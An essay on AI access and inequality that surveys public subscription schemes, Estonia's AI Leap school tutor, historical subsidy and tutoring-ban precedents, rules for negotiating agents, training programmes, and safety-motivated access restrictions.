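A programme that covers only some people can create a new gap. In July 2026 Malaysia offered free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 (The Star, *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM*, 2026). In October it promised 100,000 more after an encouraging response (Abd. Halim, *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*, 2026). Several million Malaysians are in that age group, so most will not get a free subscription. Two young applicants for the same first job may now differ because only one got a place in the programme.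 The programme narrows the class gap if the subscriptions go mostly to poorer applicants, but probably widens it if they go to whoever hears about the offer first.

### Estonia's schools

Estonia's AI Leap, described by Apolitical, a website for public servants, is the best-documented national scheme. The scheme covered all 154 upper secondary schools from the start, with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers. Teachers got training and paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2025. Pupils got a special app in late January 2026, after a change in the law let schools use it.

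The app runs on ChatGPT but works like the guarded tutors described earlier. When a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Its developers keep testing it against 19 criteria of good tutoring and adjust it when it falls short. The pilot year had a budget of €4 million, half of it from private partners. That is about €160 for each pupil and teacher, including training and research.

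By March 2026, 71% of teachers and 7,700 pupils had activated their accounts, and just under half of those pupils used the app each week. OpenAI says its education product reaches over 20,000 students in Estonia, which is about the number the programme covers. Fewer than a fifth of that number used the app weekly in March, although pupils had only had two months to start.

Between 64% and 90% of Estonian pupils already used commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork before the programme began, so low use of the programme's tutor doesn't mean that they avoid AI. The tutor holds back answers and competes with free chatbots that supply them, and pupils don't seem to like it much. In the first-year survey, 182 people gave the app an average of 3.07 out of 5, and the share unlikely to recommend it was 27.5 percentage points larger than the share of enthusiasts. These figures come from *OpenAI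 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on AI in schools. Pupils had reacted more warmly in autumn 2025, when about 900 of them tested the app.

Pupils may not choose the version of AI that is best for learning, so a school that supplies that version still needs teachers to get pupils to use it.

Schools also differ in how well they manage that. For *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in Estonia's teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, a participant in the programme's student scheme interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers in five schools. The biggest surprise was the gap between the schools. In some, people couldn't create an account or change a password. Five schools can't represent all 154, but the interviews show that use can be very unequal even when entitlement is equal.

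Estonia's programme includes a randomised trial, which the University of Tartu is running with Stanford and OpenAI. The trial's results on learning were due by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's November report did not include any. In that report, OpenAI warns governments that account activations and satisfaction aren't evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that suppliers can't block. Estonia has widened AI Leap across general and vocational education for 2026/27, according to Eurydice, the EU's network for information on school systems. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026), a local newspaper's review of the first year, reports that the larger changes in teaching are still to come.

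The programme also depends on companies it doesn't control. AI Leap commissioned a risk assessment from ethicists at the University of Tartu, who listed 12 risks. One is that a supplier raises its price until the app becomes a burden on the state budget. Another is that an Estonian-built replacement is worse and less secure. A country that buys access for its schools therefore keeps the absolute gain only while it can afford the contract.

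Public provision does little to stop some families from buying better access. AI Leap can remove the advantage of attending a school with a good licence, but Ines's parents could still pay for a better assistant at home.

### The precedent of school internet

The United States ran a larger experiment with school access in the 1990s. From 1998 the E-Rate programme spent up to $2.25 billion a year on internet connections for schools and libraries. It paid between 20% and 90% of the cost, with higher rates for schools with poorer pupils.

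In *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan (2006) studied the effect of an internet subsidy on California's public schools. By 2000 the state had about 66% more classrooms with internet connections than it would have had without the subsidy. Schools in cities and schools with many Black and Hispanic pupils responded most. But they did not find a significant effect on test scores.

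The subsidy therefore increased connections, but better results did not appear within two years. That may have been too short a time, and few teachers then had good lessons to put online. The finding still matches those for the Peruvian laptops and the Romanian computers. AI differs because a well-instructed assistant can supply the lesson itself, as in the Nigerian course, but only if pupils use it that way. A government that pays only for AI licences would expand access, as the E-Rate did, without ensuring that pupils get good lessons.

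### More supply

Governments can also try to make AI cheaper for everyone. Leicht thinks the surest way is to build many data centres. Chips that come into use this year would make access more equal in three years. Leicht expects limits on construction to make access scarcer, and urges people who oppose rapid building on safety grounds to reconsider. Countries outside the United States could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contract that guarantees access to the best models. A company that broke the contract would lose the power supply to its expensive data centre.

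The scheme favours countries with spare energy and enough bargaining power to enforce the contract. Adding capacity also doesn't determine who gets to use it. Frazier points out that the largest companies are first in line for additional tokens and can pay millions for them.

Extra computing capacity probably helps poorer users most when it goes to ordinary assistants. If every tier doubled its limits, a student who used to run out of messages could finish the evening's work, while one who never came close to the old limit would gain nothing, because a person can only read and write so many messages a day. Agents don't have that ceiling. A firm with a hundred agents can find work for a hundred more, even if each adds less than the last. Cheaper computing could therefore narrow the gap between two students but widen the gap between a tenant and a large landlord.

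Competition works in the same direction as capacity, so long as people can switch providers. A government can protect it by blocking mergers between leading developers and making sure users can take their data and settings to a rival. Open-weight models help too, but Sharp and colleagues note that once the model is free, the scarce resources are computing power and engineering skill, which richer organisations have more of. A school that downloads a good model still needs a server and somebody to run it. Most people will find it easier to use a model that a company hosts, but they will then depend on that company.

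### Limits at the top

Any cap on the AI services rich families may buy would resemble the bans on private tutoring that two countries have tried. In 1980 South Korea's military government banned almost all private tutoring, partly to stop wealthy families from buying an advantage in university entrance exams. Families who could afford it kept hiring tutors in secret, at higher prices that covered the risk of getting caught. The government relaxed the ban in stages, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2000. By 2024 about 80% of Korean schoolchildren had private lessons.

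In July 2021 China banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects for children in compulsory education, and prohibited any tutoring in those subjects at weekends and in holidays. By early 2022 the Ministry of Education reported that the number of tutoring centres in those subjects had fallen by more than 90%. Some of the tutoring moved into private homes, and the ministry issued rules against tutors posing as domestic staff.

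A ban that some families evade can improve the richest children's chances. Suppose 100 children compete for 20 university places, and tutoring doubles the weight of a child's application. At first, 60 children have tutors. A ban then makes tutoring so expensive that only the 10 richest families continue in secret.

| Children | Average chance before the ban | Average chance after the ban |
|---|---|---|
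| 10 whose families evade it | 25% | 36% |
| 50 whose families give up tutoring | 25% | 18% |
| 40 who never had tutors | 12.5% | 18% |

The ban helps the poorest children, as intended, but it helps the richest even more, and both gains come at the expense of families in the middle. Whether this counts as less stratification depends on which gap matters most. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern follows whenever the richest people find it easiest to break the rule.

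People would get around a ban on high-priced AI tiers faster than a ban on tutors. A family could subscribe to a foreign service, run an open-weight model or use a parent's account at work. The ban would also affect very few people, since only about one in 500 Bank of America households spends over $100 a month on AI. Sharp and colleagues worry that caps on agents could hold back innovation. They also worry that governments won't know what to cap if they act early, and that the advantage may already be entrenched if they wait.

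A cap makes more sense within a single contest. A regulator can limit what a rich organisation gains from its agents by grouping letters by argument instead of counting them, and need not police anyone's subscription. This removes relative gains without reducing absolute ones.

### Changing the contest

Supervised exams work in a similar way, because a subscription can raise a pupil's mark only by helping them learn. Employers can do the same by replacing the cover letter with a short supervised task. Both take staff time to watch and mark, and Ines keeps whatever advantage she got from better lessons at home.

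Agents that bargain call for different rules, starting with a right to use them. Pattison and colleagues describe how online platforms can block agents through technical barriers and terms of service. Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* all restrict automated access, and in a case that Amazon brought against the AI company Perplexity, a court has moved towards requiring the platform's permission as well as the user's. Giving households free agents won't help them bargain with shops that block those agents while using their own pricing software.

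The paper proposes that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an AI agent instead. Agents would have to declare their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents. A platform could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, using the mildest measure that works. Platforms have a case for some restrictions, since badly behaved agents can overload a site and stolen accounts are hard to tell from legitimate ones. But a right to delegate costs the public very little, and it would let weaker parties use whatever assistants they already have.

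A stricter rule would require each side to disclose which model it uses. In Anthropic's office market, people with weaker agents didn't notice they were getting worse prices, so a warning might have led some of them to upgrade, negotiate for themselves or walk away. Disclosure to the other side is riskier. In the price negotiations that Zhu and colleagues studied, sellers raised their prices when buyers' agents revealed large budgets, and a seller who learns that the buyer has a weak agent might do the same. It would be safer to tell each person how the two agents compare but keep that comparison from the agents.

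A marketplace could go further and let agents deal only with agents of similar strength. No public market seems to have tried this with AI. If it worked as in Liang and Xu's negotiations between two OpenAI models, matching would move 7 to 10 percentage points of the profit back to the weaker side while barely reducing the total. Matching is harder when the weaker side has no equal to deal with. A tenant, for example, can't just find a landlord with a similarly weak agent. The rule would have to make the landlord use a weaker agent or supply the tenant with an equal one. Supplying an equal agent is better because it keeps the stronger model's absolute gains.

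An agent's strength would also be hard to measure, because its instructions can matter more than its model. A rule that matched models by name could therefore miss most of the difference between a well-instructed agent and a badly instructed one.

### Teaching people to use AI

Training addresses the gap that remains when everyone has the same assistant. In October 2026, Abu Dhabi announced a large programme to teach AI skills to citizens, residents and government employees (The National, *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills*, 2026). Malta makes its course a condition of the free subscription.

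The evidence that training helps is encouraging but thin. Park reports a survey by the think tank ThinkYoung of 5,000 pupils in ten European countries, in which 79% had used AI for homework but only 47% had been shown how. Among pupils whose teachers gave no guidance on AI, 36% had it do their assignments, compared with 18% of those who got guidance. Teachers who give guidance may also set better assignments, so guidance may not explain the whole difference. Anand and Idan's experiment provides stronger evidence. In it, a simple list of topics, handed out by lottery, seemed to help the weakest students most.

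A person who learns to question an AI assistant's answers makes fewer mistakes whatever anyone else knows, so much of the benefit of this skill is absolute. Its effect on people's relative positions is harder to predict, because voluntary courses tend to attract people who are already ahead, as the free university courses did. Malta's figures aren't enough to resolve this, but 18,000 of its 50,000 applicants hadn't finished a two-hour course by November, and it would be useful to know who they were.

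It may therefore be better to build the skill into the product by having the assistant interview its user first, as Claude did in the office market. A school or public agency that buys assistants could require this in the contract. The same money would then reach people who would never sign up for a course.

### Restrictions for safety

Some restrictions on AI exist to prevent attacks that use it, and they conflict directly with broad access. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main drawbacks of helping more countries use advanced AI. Wider access can put dangerous capabilities in more hands and make developers race less safely. When a model can find flaws in software, even a short head start helps defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.

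The opposing argument is that those with a head start gain other advantages too. Leicht argues that restricted access hurts start-ups, slows the discovery of good uses, and could divide countries into those with the best AI and those without it. Dennis and colleagues add that powerful countries could use access to pressure weaker ones.

The strength of each side depends on what a restriction covers. Blocking a few dangerous uses of a public model, as Anthropic does with Fable, doesn't hurt Ines and Callum or change anyone's position in ordinary competition. Keeping a whole model from the public for months hurts them a little on homework, and hurts a small firm much more if its larger rival has the model. A company that permanently kept a model to itself would gain relative to everybody else. The case for the narrowest restriction is strong if it works, because it gives up very little absolute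 gain and could prevent very large harms.

Restrictions are also temporary, because open-weight models catch up within about a year. Approval lists therefore mainly delay the risks, which helps only if defenders use the time. Leicht suggests using it to repair software, screen orders for dangerous biological material and improve the security of data centres. If that work succeeded, developers would have less reason to hold back the next model.

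How a developer decides whom to approve also matters a good deal. A developer that approves by need considers what an applicant has to protect, so a rural hospital or a water company would qualify along with a large bank. A developer that approves by wealth gives access to whoever can pay or is already a large customer. Anthropic's rule that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos is, on its face, approval by need.

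A policy that grants access by need can still favor the wealthy if applying is expensive. Leicht expects start-ups to get on the list only if they can afford lawyers and lobbyists. If proving eligibility took 100 hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, a bank could easily pay the $30,000, but a five-person security firm might have to spend a month's payroll. If the firm didn't apply, its clients, who may include the rural hospital, would be less well defended than the bank, even though the hospital's need is just as great.

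A developer or regulator could prevent much of this cheaply by publishing its criteria, deciding within a fixed time, paying for the checks on small applicants and letting refused applicants appeal. It could also set a date on which each restriction expires unless somebody shows that the danger remains. Because the checks would stay the same, these steps would change which honest applicants get access without giving dangerous models to more people who intend harm.
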